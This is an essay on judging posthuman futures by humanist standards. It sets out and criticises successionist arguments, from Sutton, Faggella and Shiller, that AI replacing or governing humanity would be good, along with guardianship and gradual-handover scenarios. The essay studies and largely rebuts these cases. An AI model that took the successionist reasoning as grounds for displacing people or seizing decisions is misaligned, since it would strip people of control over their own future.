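# Human nature, dignity and emancipation as grounds for judging posthuman futures

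## Posthuman futures and the three humanist grounds for judging them

In a posthuman future, beings who are not human, in body or in kind, have surpassed or replaced humans. These beings might be machines that people built, or the distant descendants of people who altered their own bodies and minds. Some writers expect such a future and dread it, while others hope for it. Humanism offers one way to judge it. It holds that human beings have a worth and a capacity for self-direction, and that ethics should start from these. Humanists have based this view on a shared human nature, the dignity of each person and the hope of emancipation.

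In the best-known quarrel on the subject, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, because Musk preferred humans to the digital life forms of the future. Philosophers use the word speciesism for giving a being more weight because of its species alone, and critics call it a prejudice like racism. Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species over digital life* (2023) took the story from the New York Times. Musk told it again in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, where he was suing OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported his testimony that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

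The details are uncertain. Musk gave his account as a litigant, so he had an interest in how the story was told. Walter Isaacson's biography of him sets the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Page's side comes from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which Page argues that digital life is a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal essay, dates that conversation to 2017. The accounts agree on what divided the two men.

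In September 2025, ten years after the party, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, gathered invited guests at the New York Academy of Sciences to discuss a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond human beings that people would want it to take their place. Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described the evening in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She reported that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with that view.

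The guests disagreed with one another too. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, with only a select group of people making the transition. A researcher from a large AI company thought it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because something of the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human writing. One reporter's evening among invited guests is not enough evidence to judge how common such opinions are.

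Advances in AI have made the question practical. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, "is arriving" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). In the same month, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute among AI leaders over whether humans should willingly step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute to him the view that they should (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

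### The movements and their names

Several movements take part in this dispute, and their names are easy to confuse. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes humanism as making human value and agency the foundation for all philosophy, which is a slightly more ambitious version of the definition above. Carson's remark in New York was humanist because he judged the machine by what it would do for people. Samuel presents humanism as the successor to a medieval belief that people need God to rescue them, but some humanists are religious, and Pope Leo's 2026 encyclical appeals to human dignity against new forms of dehumanisation.

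Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* lists among transhumanist hopes indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's. Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, is an existing example. He told the Oakland court that its goal was a symbiosis of humans and AI. Transhumanists want to keep some version of humanity going, though on different hardware. A humanist can therefore be a transhumanist, as long as the improvements are meant to benefit the people who receive them.

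Samuel calls some of the other guests posthumanists because they want humanity to produce descendants that leave it behind altogether. Critical posthumanism, which is often confused with this view because of the shared name, is a movement in the humanities that rejects the privileged place of the human and its sharp border with animals and machines. Donna Haraway's essay "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) is one of its founding texts. Haraway took the cyborg, which is part organism and part machine, as a sign that the border had already broken down. She opposed divisions such as human against animal and organism against machine because she thought they had helped some people to dominate others, not because she wanted machines to replace humanity.

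Antihumanism is the view that "man" or "human nature" is a historical or ideological construction and cannot ground knowledge or ethics. Michel Foucault ended *The Order of Things* (1966) with the thought that man is a recent invention and might vanish like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. He meant the concept of man around which European scholars had organised their knowledge since about 1800, and the human species could survive its disappearance. In *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End*, the critic Adam Kirsch describes a different attitude, "Anthropocene anti-humanism", which grows out of revulsion at humanity's destructiveness and leads some people to welcome our disappearance. His book on this "revolt against humanity" pairs radical environmentalists with transhumanists, according to The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, although the two camps hold nearly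 opposite opinions about technology.

Successionism is the view that the replacement of humans by worthy machine successors would be good, or that people should not resist it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes one successionist, the AI researcher Richard Sutton, as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. Someone might also think replacement regrettable but still think resistance wrong. Effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, overlaps with successionism. Its followers want advanced AI as fast as possible, and Verdon has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning flesh and blood.

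A transhumanist and a successionist might cheer for the same laboratory. They part company over who ought to be there at the end.

### Three grounds and their questions

Human nature, inherent dignity and emancipation give humanists more definite grounds for judging a particular future than a general concern for people does. Human nature means the traits humans share as humans. It can serve as a description of the species or as a standard of what is good for its members, and humanists who appeal to it ask whether a future is good for beings like us. Inherent dignity is a worth that each person has without earning it, and that no one can lose or trade against other goods. Humanists who start from dignity ask whether a future respects each person. Emancipation is release from domination and dependence, so that people direct their own lives together, and the test is whether a future leaves them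 free.

These questions require a judge to examine different things, so a future might pass one test and fail another. Suppose a machine government gives everyone a long, healthy and sociable life, and nobody can vote it out. Someone who starts from human nature will examine the lives, and ask whether people have the friendships, work and children that creatures of their kind need. Someone who starts from dignity will ask whether the government sacrificed anyone along the way, and whether it treats the people in its care as persons or as well-kept livestock. Someone who starts from emancipation will first examine the constitution, and ask who can change it and how.

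### Features that can change a verdict

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander says he first thought the gap in values between Page and Musk was unbridgeable, but then found he could write stories that would put him on either side. In the cheerful story, the AIs resemble clever humans with recognisable hopes. They live beside us in peace, and some merge with people. The resulting group sets off to settle the galaxy, where it makes art that no human could follow and remembers its ancestors fondly. In the grim story, a paperclip maximiser, a stock example of a machine that pursues one pointless goal with enormous skill, kills everybody and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It feels nothing throughout.

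Both stories describe posthuman futures, so a single verdict on all such futures would be of little use. Much depends on the particulars, some of which come up repeatedly in the dispute.

One question is whether humans survive. The survival of the species is different from the survival of individual people. The species can end without any killing, if the last generation dies of old age, and it can continue through a small remnant after billions have died.

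Humans might also survive but decide nothing, so the question of who governs is separate from whether humans survive. In a Harvard lecture that became Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, compared people under machine rule to passengers in a very nice car. He anticipated the objection that no "we" controls the world today either. Ball granted that nobody has top-down control, but replied that humans are still collectively the prime actor on Earth, since no animal species seriously competes with them for control of its resources. He argued that machine rule would end this primacy.

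Descent is harder to define. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, that AIs are literally our descendants in the sense used in Darwinian theory. He defines a descendant as a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to, and that tends to pass the resemblance on. DNA is one means of doing this and culture is another, and AIs are inheriting human culture wholesale. By this definition, a novel is a descendant of its author, and a pebble is a descendant of the pebble that knocked it downhill. Hanson accepts both consequences, and says that lineages which soon die out are worth less. One reply was that people rarely care about descendants merely as descendants, but are attached to particular people and to humanity in general. Anyone who does judge posthuman futures by descent will have to say whether it requires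 birth or whether making and teaching are enough.

The change might come by consent, by force or by drift. Alexander tests his reaction to force by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force.

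Drift happens through acts of delegation that each make sense on their own, without any machine rebelling or any owner wanting the result. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital, and outperform competitors whose staff work with AI. If human managers only slow such a business down, they have a strong incentive to hand over control. When the same happens across the whole economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Appeals to consent raise the question of whose consent would be enough. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) complains that she cannot see where the plans she hears in San Francisco allow for the agreement of most of humanity.

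Whether the successors are conscious also matters. Alexander thinks the permanent loss of consciousness from the universe would be a loss, "maybe a total loss". Consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, he suggests, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete us will have it. Or it may be limited to a small range of systems that might not include AIs. The answer affects moral status, the standing of a being whose interests or claims count for its own sake, because a being that feels nothing arguably has no interests. Alexander would also accept successors more readily if they cared about art and philosophy and were clearly many distinct individuals, so even a conscious hive mind might seem to him a poor successor.

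### Five futures

Five futures can serve as test cases. Each fixes some of the features above, so we can see which features a verdict depends on. They are more clear-cut than anything likely to happen, and Alexander expects something between his two stories.

| Future | Do humans survive? | Who governs? | Do the successors descend from humans? | How does the change come? | Do the successors have experiences? |
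|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship | Yes, and they live well | Machines | Only as things humans made | Open | Open |
| Gradual enhancement | Their line does, much altered | The altered people | Yes, by birth and by design | Many choices over generations | Presumably |
| Voluntary handover | No | Machines, once humans are gone | Only as things humans made | Free consent | Yes |
| Forced replacement | No | Machines | Only as things humans made | Force | Yes, and better lives than ours |
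| Unconscious replacement | No | Machines | Only as things humans made | Open | No |

In guardianship, humans live well while machines make every important decision. Teslo describes a similar vision, common among people who build AI, in which humanity gives up control of its future and is kept in comfort in a civilisation it no longer directs. One of them told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other and that it was much better than everyone dying. Musk has said that people living under superintelligence will be like pet Labradors, a remark that thezvi quotes from the Axios report in *Being Against Handoverism*.

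Using machines for large tasks is not guardianship. In the reply that thezvi reprints, Amodei separates governance by AI, which he opposes, from AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug, about which his opinion is mixed. The important decisions are those that settle how a society lives and where it is going. Teslo calls the guardianship vision "handover", which can be confused with voluntary handover. But humans go on existing in the future she describes, and for that reason she distinguishes its supporters from successionists.

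In gradual enhancement, people alter themselves over generations until they share little with us. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that we would be the first species to design its own descendants, and that a "merge" with machines was our best chance of surviving superintelligence. The most extreme form of enhancement is uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. The article argues that uploaded people could swap memories so easily that the boundaries between individuals would blur, and that we would have to class them as a new species. It also asks who would be allowed to join.

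Alexander doubts that a merger will happen by default, since people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and engines could beat engines alone, but the human no longer adds anything. We can still ask whether a merger would be good, even if it is unlikely. That is hard to judge because each generation may differ only a little from its parents, while the first and the last have almost nothing in common.

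In voluntary handover, humans freely stop having children and leave the world to conscious machines, and nobody dies early. Alexander's cheerful story is close to this, except that he allows for humans dying out because sex robots were more fun than real relationships. That would be drift, because the test case requires people to knowingly choose the handover.

In forced replacement, conscious machines with better lives than ours remove us. The scenario gives the machines better lives to rule out the objection that the world has become worse for whoever lives in it. Any remaining objection has to concern the removal itself or what disappears with us.

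In unconscious replacement, the machines that remain feel nothing. They might make only paperclips, but they might also build cities, prove theorems and write affectionate histories of humankind. A visitor might be unable to tell them from conscious successors. The definition covers any way humans could disappear, whether by force, by gradual drift or with a kind of consent, if the last people believed that someone would be there to enjoy the world they were leaving.

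## The case for letting machines replace humanity

Three of the five futures end with no humans, and some people argue that such an ending would be good. One is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and reward. Landymore reported in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who often criticises Silicon Valley, believes few people want humanity to get out of the way, but that those few are very influential.

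Successionists give different reasons for letting machines replace humanity, and a reader can reject one while accepting another. Some think evolution will bring this about whatever we do. Others think the successors would be better than we are, or that a world of machine minds would contain more happiness than a human one.

### The argument from inevitability

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an evolutionary version of the argument in *Mind Children* (1988). For most of the history of life, genes carried what each generation passed to the next. Humans added culture, which spreads by teaching and writing but still depends on human bodies. Moravec expected robots to remove that dependence. Once machines could design and build other machines, he argued, culture could develop without us, and machines would outcompete our genes after billions of years of evolution.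 He thought of the machines as our children, hence the title. In a 1989 article, which Truthdig quotes, he called himself a writer who "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has reached its last century.

Sutton's version is easier to test. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he set it out in four steps, which lead to a fifth:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
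2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. So power will pass to AIs, or to humans whom AI has augmented.

Patel accepted all of this, but the first and fourth steps can be disputed. The first step is meant to rule out a worldwide halt, but people who disagree about almost everything can still agree to stop one thing. Governments on both sides of the Cold War joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and superintelligence may not, so the precedent weakens the first step but does not refute it. The fourth step has a gap too, because law, ownership and force also decide who has power, and the cleverest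 people do not run most countries. Sutton could answer that the differences among people are tiny beside the gap between people and a superintelligence, and that occupying land first has not let chimpanzees keep much of it. That answer makes the fourth step plausible but not certain.

Even if all the steps are true, the conclusion still covers augmented humans, so it fits gradual enhancement as well as replacement. It also leaves open whether either would be good. Sutton usually supplies that judgement himself. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. He told an audience in Singapore that the outcome was an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

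The phrase "in which case" relies on an unstated premise, that we should welcome whatever is bound to happen. Nobody believes this about other things. Everyone will die, but that does not make death good or murder harmless. Evolution does not support the premise either, since natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of itself, including parasites such as tapeworms. The advice not to resist has a point only if resistance could change the outcome, and then succession is not inevitable.

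Sutton has a separate reason for pride. He told Patel that, from the point of view of the universe, there are four great stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways.

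This is a good reason to think the transition is important. But important events can be terrible, and the universe has no point of view, so it cannot be pleased. Landymore also finds it odd that humans in such stories are expendable, yet have a special role in the cosmos as the stepping stone to something better. Nobody has explained where that role comes from.

Sutton also told Patel that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad," so he is open to change. Patel replied that it depends on the change, since the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and a Russian who had lost patience with the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind to expect. In the same interview, Sutton granted that some successions could turn out badly and said that change should be voluntary, not imposed. These concessions weaken his case considerably, because a succession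 that might turn out badly is not an unqualified good, and people who are entitled to refuse a change are also entitled to resist it.

### The argument from superior successors

According to Landymore, Sutton told the Wall Street Journal that nothing about humankind is "sacred", and that our disappearance would be acceptable if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. This condition is part of a different argument, which does not depend on inevitability.

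Dan Faggella, who convened the New York symposium, has done the most to develop it. His worthy successor is one that you would gladly let decide the future of life in humanity's place, and he gives two criteria for it. It must be conscious, and it must have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and to bring new powers and new kinds of experience into the world. In New York he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to be carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have forms of bliss that we cannot imagine, he asked, why should we not let it? His reasoning comes to this:

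1. Conscious experience, and the power to create new forms of it, are what make the universe valuable.
2. Machines could have far more of both than humans have.
3. Whoever has the most of what makes the universe valuable should decide its future.
4. So we should build such machines and let them decide, even if humanity comes to an end.

A humanist can accept much of the first premise. Faggella told the Wall Street Journal that opposable thumbs will not be the seat of all moral value forever, and hardly anyone thinks they are now. If conscious and inventive aliens arrived, most of us would agree that their lives mattered. The second premise is a prediction about machines that do not yet exist.

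The third premise is the weak one, because being better than other people does not entitle anyone to what they already have. Excellence may earn someone admiration, or a job for which others have chosen them. But if a couple down the road were kinder and more patient than you, knew more mathematics, and would bring up your children better, they still would have no right to take your children, let alone your house. Scott Alexander makes a related point about his imagined alien fleet in Astral Codex Ten. He thinks that basic rights to life, liberty and property settle the matter, and that if the aliens want to kill us, "they're not as superior to us as they think". An AI that cleared us out of the way would therefore fail any test of moral superiority. A successionist could appeal instead to creative superiority, which even a murderer can have, but being a brilliant composer does not give someone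 a right to your house either.

Faggella defines a worthy successor by what you would gladly prefer, so the definition requires consent and rules out conquest. But this means the argument cannot persuade anyone who would never gladly hand over the future. For that person, no successor is worthy, and nothing in the definition shows that they are mistaken. The definition also leaves unclear whether "you" means each person, most people or some smaller group.

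Sutton prefers to compare AIs to children. He asked the Wall Street Journal whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would be horrified, and if AIs are conscious, the comparison deserves an answer. Patel's answer was that parents do not plan their children's whole lives but do try to teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, and that they would worry about giving power to a generation of Nazis, even human ones. So even if we call the machines our offspring, we still need to ask what they would do.

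### The argument from total welfare

The philosopher Derek Shiller argued for replacement in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) without appealing to destiny or anyone's right to rule. He started from the modest principle that we have a strong reason to give future generations a significantly better world if it requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. He then assumed that people will be able to make artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose, including traits that would give them better lives than ours. He concluded that "we should engineer our extinction", as quoted in Truthdig, so that the planet's resources can go to these creatures.

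Shiller's claim concerns better lives. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom added the matter of quantity in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021). Software copies quickly and might run on little energy, so a given stock of resources could support a huge number of digital minds, and some of these might get far more welfare from each unit of resources than a human can. Shulman and Bostrom did not recommend replacement, but their observations supply what the strongest welfare argument needs:

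1. An outcome is better the more welfare it contains in total, whoever has that welfare.
2. Machines can have welfare.
3. The same resources would produce more total welfare in machines than in humans.
4. We should bring about the better outcome.
5. So we should let machines replace us.

The invented figures below illustrate the reasoning. Welfare is measured in units, zero marks a life neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, and every row uses the same resources.

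| Invented world | Number of minds | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |
| Many modest machine minds | 1,000 billion | 1 | 1,000 billion |
| Fewer, flourishing machine minds | 10 billion | 20 | 200 billion |
| Machines that feel nothing | 1,000 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Machines that suffer | 1,000 billion | −1 | −1,000 billion |

The modest machines have ten times the humans' total welfare, although each has only a tenth of a human's welfare. Their total would still be higher if each had slightly more than a hundredth.

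The result depends on the first premise, which philosophers call the total view in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different people in them. If we rank outcomes by average welfare instead, the human outcome is better, because the humans have ten times the average welfare of the modest machines. A third approach counts an outcome as worse only if it is worse for someone. On that approach, failing to build the machines is not worse for anyone, since they would never exist, but removing people would be much worse for them.

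Many philosophers reject the total view because it implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with wonderful lives, a sufficiently large population with lives barely worth living would be better. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) gives a version that compares a billion humans with deeply fulfilled lives to a hundred trillion AIs that only just prefer being switched on to being switched off. The AIs have greater total welfare if each has slightly more than a hundred-thousandth of a human's welfare. A defender of the total view can reply that we are bad at imagining large numbers, and that every rival view has ugly consequences too. The average view, for example, implies that adding people who are glad to be alive makes things worse if they are a little less happy than everyone else.

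Shiller's own argument avoids this trouble. It corresponds to the third row of the table, where the machines have both a higher average and a higher total. Its weak point is the claim that replacement would come at a "comparatively small cost to ourselves". A generation that agreed to be the last would give up children and grandchildren, which many people would say was most of what they had hoped for. Whether extinction is bad beyond such losses and the deaths themselves is a further question. The fourth premise of the total argument is also open to dispute, since some ways of bringing about a better outcome may be wrong. Neither argument works if the machines feel nothing.

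### Expert opinion on machines that feel

No one has a test for experience in a machine, so the evidence for the second premise is largely expert opinion. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 academics in philosophy, cognitive science and other fields, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

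The median participant put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that someone will ever create one at 73%. The median estimates for creating one were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Some participants had lowered their estimates to allow for the possibility that a catastrophe would end the work first.

Several writers used a familiar argument that machines could be conscious. If a conscious brain were replaced bit by bit with artificial parts that did the same jobs, the person would go on thinking and talking as before, and it seems implausible that their experience would fade while their thought continued. Sceptics answered that experience might need living tissue, or that no computation is enough to produce it.

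Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The differences between groups give some reason to take this warning seriously. The median estimate for 2040 was 50.5% among researchers on digital minds and 50% among AI specialists, but 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and only 15% among the forecasters. The forecasters' much lower estimate matters because they make predictions for a living, though seven forecasters are too few to settle anything.

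The welfare argument also requires the machines to have good lives, and the experts disagreed about whether they would. Overall, they leaned slightly towards expecting positive welfare, because designers might aim for well-being and digital minds might be able to improve themselves. Others expected mistreatment, neglect or suffering during training. If they are right, the last row of the table applies, and the total view counts heavily against replacement. The median participant expected digital minds' combined capacity for welfare, which includes suffering as well as happiness, to match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, supposing that the first was a machine-learning system built by 2040.

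### The quarrel among AI's own observers

People who build and study AI argued about successionism on internet forums in 2025 and 2026. One critic conceded that it would be hard to justify a theory of value that counted only beings of flesh and blood. The critic objected to successionism because they favoured humans as people favour their own families, and argued that nobody should sterilise or kill their relatives to make room for cleverer and kinder strangers. The critic accepted slow change, as long as each generation endorsed the next and counted for its own sake.

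An opponent answered that people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and are right to try to suppress it. Others thought this a bad comparison, because cruelty destroys other things we care about and love of family need not. The opponent replied that a preference for humans could do so too, if it left no room in the world for AIs that feel. The exchange shows that being inborn is not enough to justify a preference. Whether the preference for humans is a prejudice is a separate question.

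Another critic told a story in which a stranger offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of everything you like about it, including greenness and birdsong. When you say you prefer real plants, he calls you backward. The critic thought successionists treat love and happiness the same way, by picking out an abstract quality and multiplying it. Maximising many of these qualities gives bad results. By one standard mathematical measure of complexity, for instance, random noise is as complex as anything can be.

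Successionism's defenders objected that plastic plants are obviously worse. One of them described a forest that would be better, with trees the size of redwoods, walkways between their branches, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, no ticks, and wolves that never attack. The same writer pointed out that loggers have cut most American forests several times over, so the woods people now want to protect are poor replacements. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks nothing natural can be improved. But the writer would not put the new forest everywhere, because variety has value too. The argument therefore supports adding better things to the world but stops short of replacing what is there.

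The forest critic also claimed that people may keep their place in the world without proving that they deserve it. A commenter objected that AI companies could say the same about their business plans, and a powerful AI could say it about the galaxy. This objection overlooks the difference between keeping what you have and taking what others have. The commenter also made a better point, that humans might gradually lose control of the future even if every machine respected every property right. A right to defend one's place offers little protection against such a gradual loss of control.

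### Concern for AI minds without replacement

Some people want to give conscious machines the moral consideration they are owed and keep humanity as well. One is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Faggella interviewed in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, an episode of a series on worthy successors. As the title indicates, Carlsmith's successor is a wiser, AI-powered civilisation, and a civilisation can succeed an earlier one with many of the same people still in it.

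Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has worked out a proposal in mathematical form. An agent with identity pattern *u*, meaning its particular memories, values and relationships, should aim to increase

*S*(*u*) = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

where *w*(*i*) is the well-being of each being *i*, and *c*(*i*) is how strongly that being carries the agent's pattern. If *c* is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else, the formula describes an egoist. If *c* is 1 for every being that can feel, it describes a utilitarian who would accept replacement by anything slightly happier. Hendrycks wants something in between, and he applies the formula to communities as well as to individuals.

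The important step is his rule for shared information. When beings carry the same piece of a pattern, such as a language, each gets an equal share of the credit for it. In the simplest case, that piece then contributes the average well-being of its carriers, however many there are. In the invented example, the piece contributes in proportion to 10 if only the 10 billion humans carry it. If the 1,000 billion barely contented machines carry it too, the average falls to about 1.1. Adding the machines is therefore a loss from the community's standpoint, and the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow.

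The rule is a weaker objection to Shiller. If the flourishing machines in the third row learned everything that humans share, the same piece would contribute 20 instead of 10. Hendrycks could still count the loss of private memories and friendships that only particular humans have, but he would have to show that this loss outweighs the gain. His formula also gives different communities different answers. Under it, a society of AIs that carried little of our history would have little reason to care about us. This is partly why he wants AIs to form lasting relationships with people, and would restrict their autonomy until they have.

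Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion is simpler. They compared giving everything to digital minds, giving everything to humans, and giving 99.99% to digital minds and the rest to humans. The third option achieves almost everything that the total view recommends, and if digital minds make the economy vastly richer, the remaining 0.01% could keep humans in great comfort. In the invented example, keeping all 10 billion humans uses up all of today's resources. If resources grew a thousandfold, the same humans would need only a thousandth of them. An all-machine world of modest minds would then contain 1,000,000 billion units of welfare, and a shared world 999,100 billion. Keeping humanity would therefore reduce total welfare by 0.09%, though a strict believer in the total view would have to regret even that loss.

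## Judging by human nature

The welfare argument for replacement treats a unit of welfare as the same in a person and a machine. People who judge by human nature think that what makes a life go well depends on the kind of creature living it. On their view, a future might contain a great deal of happiness and still be bad for human beings.

Someone who calls a future "contrary to human nature" may only be predicting that it will not work. In *Our Posthuman Future*, a talk about his book of the same name, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) blamed the failure of revolutionary regimes from France to Cambodia on false beliefs about what people are like. He said communist governments wrongly expected citizens to care about humanity as they cared about their families, an expectation he traced to Marx.

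This objection holds only while human nature stays the same, as Fukuyama himself saw. Earlier social engineers had crude tools such as labour camps, and he feared that people with a real science of the brain would have better ones. If they could make us love strangers as we love our children, communism might work. Anyone who still objected would have to show that the change itself was bad, not just predict whether communism would work.

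### Traits that humans typically have

Fukuyama defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes rather than surroundings. He uses "typical" in the statistical sense. People's heights, for example, vary but cluster around an average, and nobody is four metres tall.

The philosopher Edouard Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, defended a similar definition, in which human nature is the set of properties that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. These properties include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak and the fear of unexpected noises. The belief that water is wet is not part of human nature, although nearly everybody holds it, because people learn it by touching water. Big Questions Online's *Is There Such a Thing as ‘Human Nature’?* calls this the statistical concept. Machery compares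 it to the descriptions in a field guide to birds.

He was answering David Hull, a philosopher of biology who argued in 1986 that humans have no essence, meaning a set of properties that all humans have and that make them human. Hull's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Members of a species vary, because their genes and the conditions in which they grow up vary.
2. So a species rarely has a trait that all its members share and no other species has.
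3. Where a species does have such a trait, this is a temporary accident, and an animal born without the trait would still belong to the species.
4. So no such trait makes an animal a member of its species, and humans are no exception.

A child who never learns to speak is still human, for example. Machery accepts the argument but thinks it doesn't affect his own concept, since he never required every human to have the traits on his list. But his concept then gives no grounds for condemning anything. He says that human nature might change, and that there is nothing wrong with lacking the properties that belong to it. If gradual enhancement gave our descendants four arms and no fear of noise, a biologist using Machery's concept would have to revise the description of human nature, but would have no basis for objecting to the change.

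### What is good for a creature of its kind

Aristotle thought that a thing's nature included the mature form it ought to reach, as an acorn ought to become an oak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* sets out his argument about humans. The first premise is that if things of some kind have a characteristic function, a good one performs it well, as a good eye sees well. The second is that the characteristic function of human beings is to exercise reason. Aristotle concluded that a good human being lives by reason and does it well.

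Philippa Foot gave this approach a modern form in *Natural Goodness* (2001), which caused considerable controversy, according to *Philippa Foot* in The Philosophers' Magazine. Foot thought that we judge people as we judge plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots, so one without them is defective, as is a wolf that eats with the pack but does not hunt with it. Humans get much of what they need by trusting one another's promises, so someone who breaks promises lacks something a human being should have.

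Michael Thompson explained the kind of statement on which such judgements rest. "The domestic cat has four legs" describes a form of life, and we can use it to judge that a three-legged cat is missing something. The statement remains true when one cat loses a leg in an accident, and Thompson argues that it could be true even if most cats did not have four legs. Machery's concept differs mainly on this last point, because it excludes from human nature any trait that most humans lack.

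Evolutionary biologists do not use the idea of a form that members of a species ought to reach. Rosalind Hursthouse, who shares Foot's approach, replies that ethics concerns humans as they are now and for a few thousand years around the present. Thompson replies that we already rely on the human form of life when we understand ourselves as creatures that eat, breathe and feel pain, so we do not learn it from biology. Critics point out that everyday thinking about kinds of creatures also attributes essences to races and sexes, and is not evidence that such essences exist.

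Martha Nussbaum's version does not try to read ethics off biology. She asks what a life must contain for us to judge it fully human, and expects people to answer by ethical argument. Her answer is a list of ten central capabilities:

- a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
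- affiliation with others
- a relationship with other species
- play
- control over one's environment, including a share in political choices

A capability is a real opportunity, which a person may choose not to take. Someone who is fasting has the capability to eat well, unlike someone who is starving.

If ethical judgement produces the list, it is hard to see what "human nature" adds. The concept at least keeps attention on creatures with long childhoods and bodies that fall ill. Critics have also complained that a norm for the whole species disrespects deaf communities, whose members may not think they are missing anything.

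The list is useful for judging guardianship. Machine rulers could provide health, play and company, perhaps better than any human government has, but they could not give people a share in political choices while making every important decision themselves. Alasdair MacIntyre, another modern Aristotelian, thinks that human flourishing consists mainly in becoming someone who can reason independently about what to do. On his view, we would also need to ask how many people living under the machines had learned to do this.

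### Fukuyama's Factor X

Fukuyama wants human nature to support rights as well as describe the species. He gives the name Factor X to a whole that includes moral choice, reason, language, sociability, emotion and consciousness, and he thinks human dignity rests on it. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, an essay for the magazine Foreign Policy, connected this shared essence with political equality. Together with the talk, the essay supports the following argument:

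1. People differ in looks and intelligence, but they share an essence that matters far more than these differences.
2. They have equal rights because they share it.
3. Genetic enhancement would let the rich give their children advantages that those children would pass on.
4. Over generations, humanity might divide into groups that no longer shared a nature.
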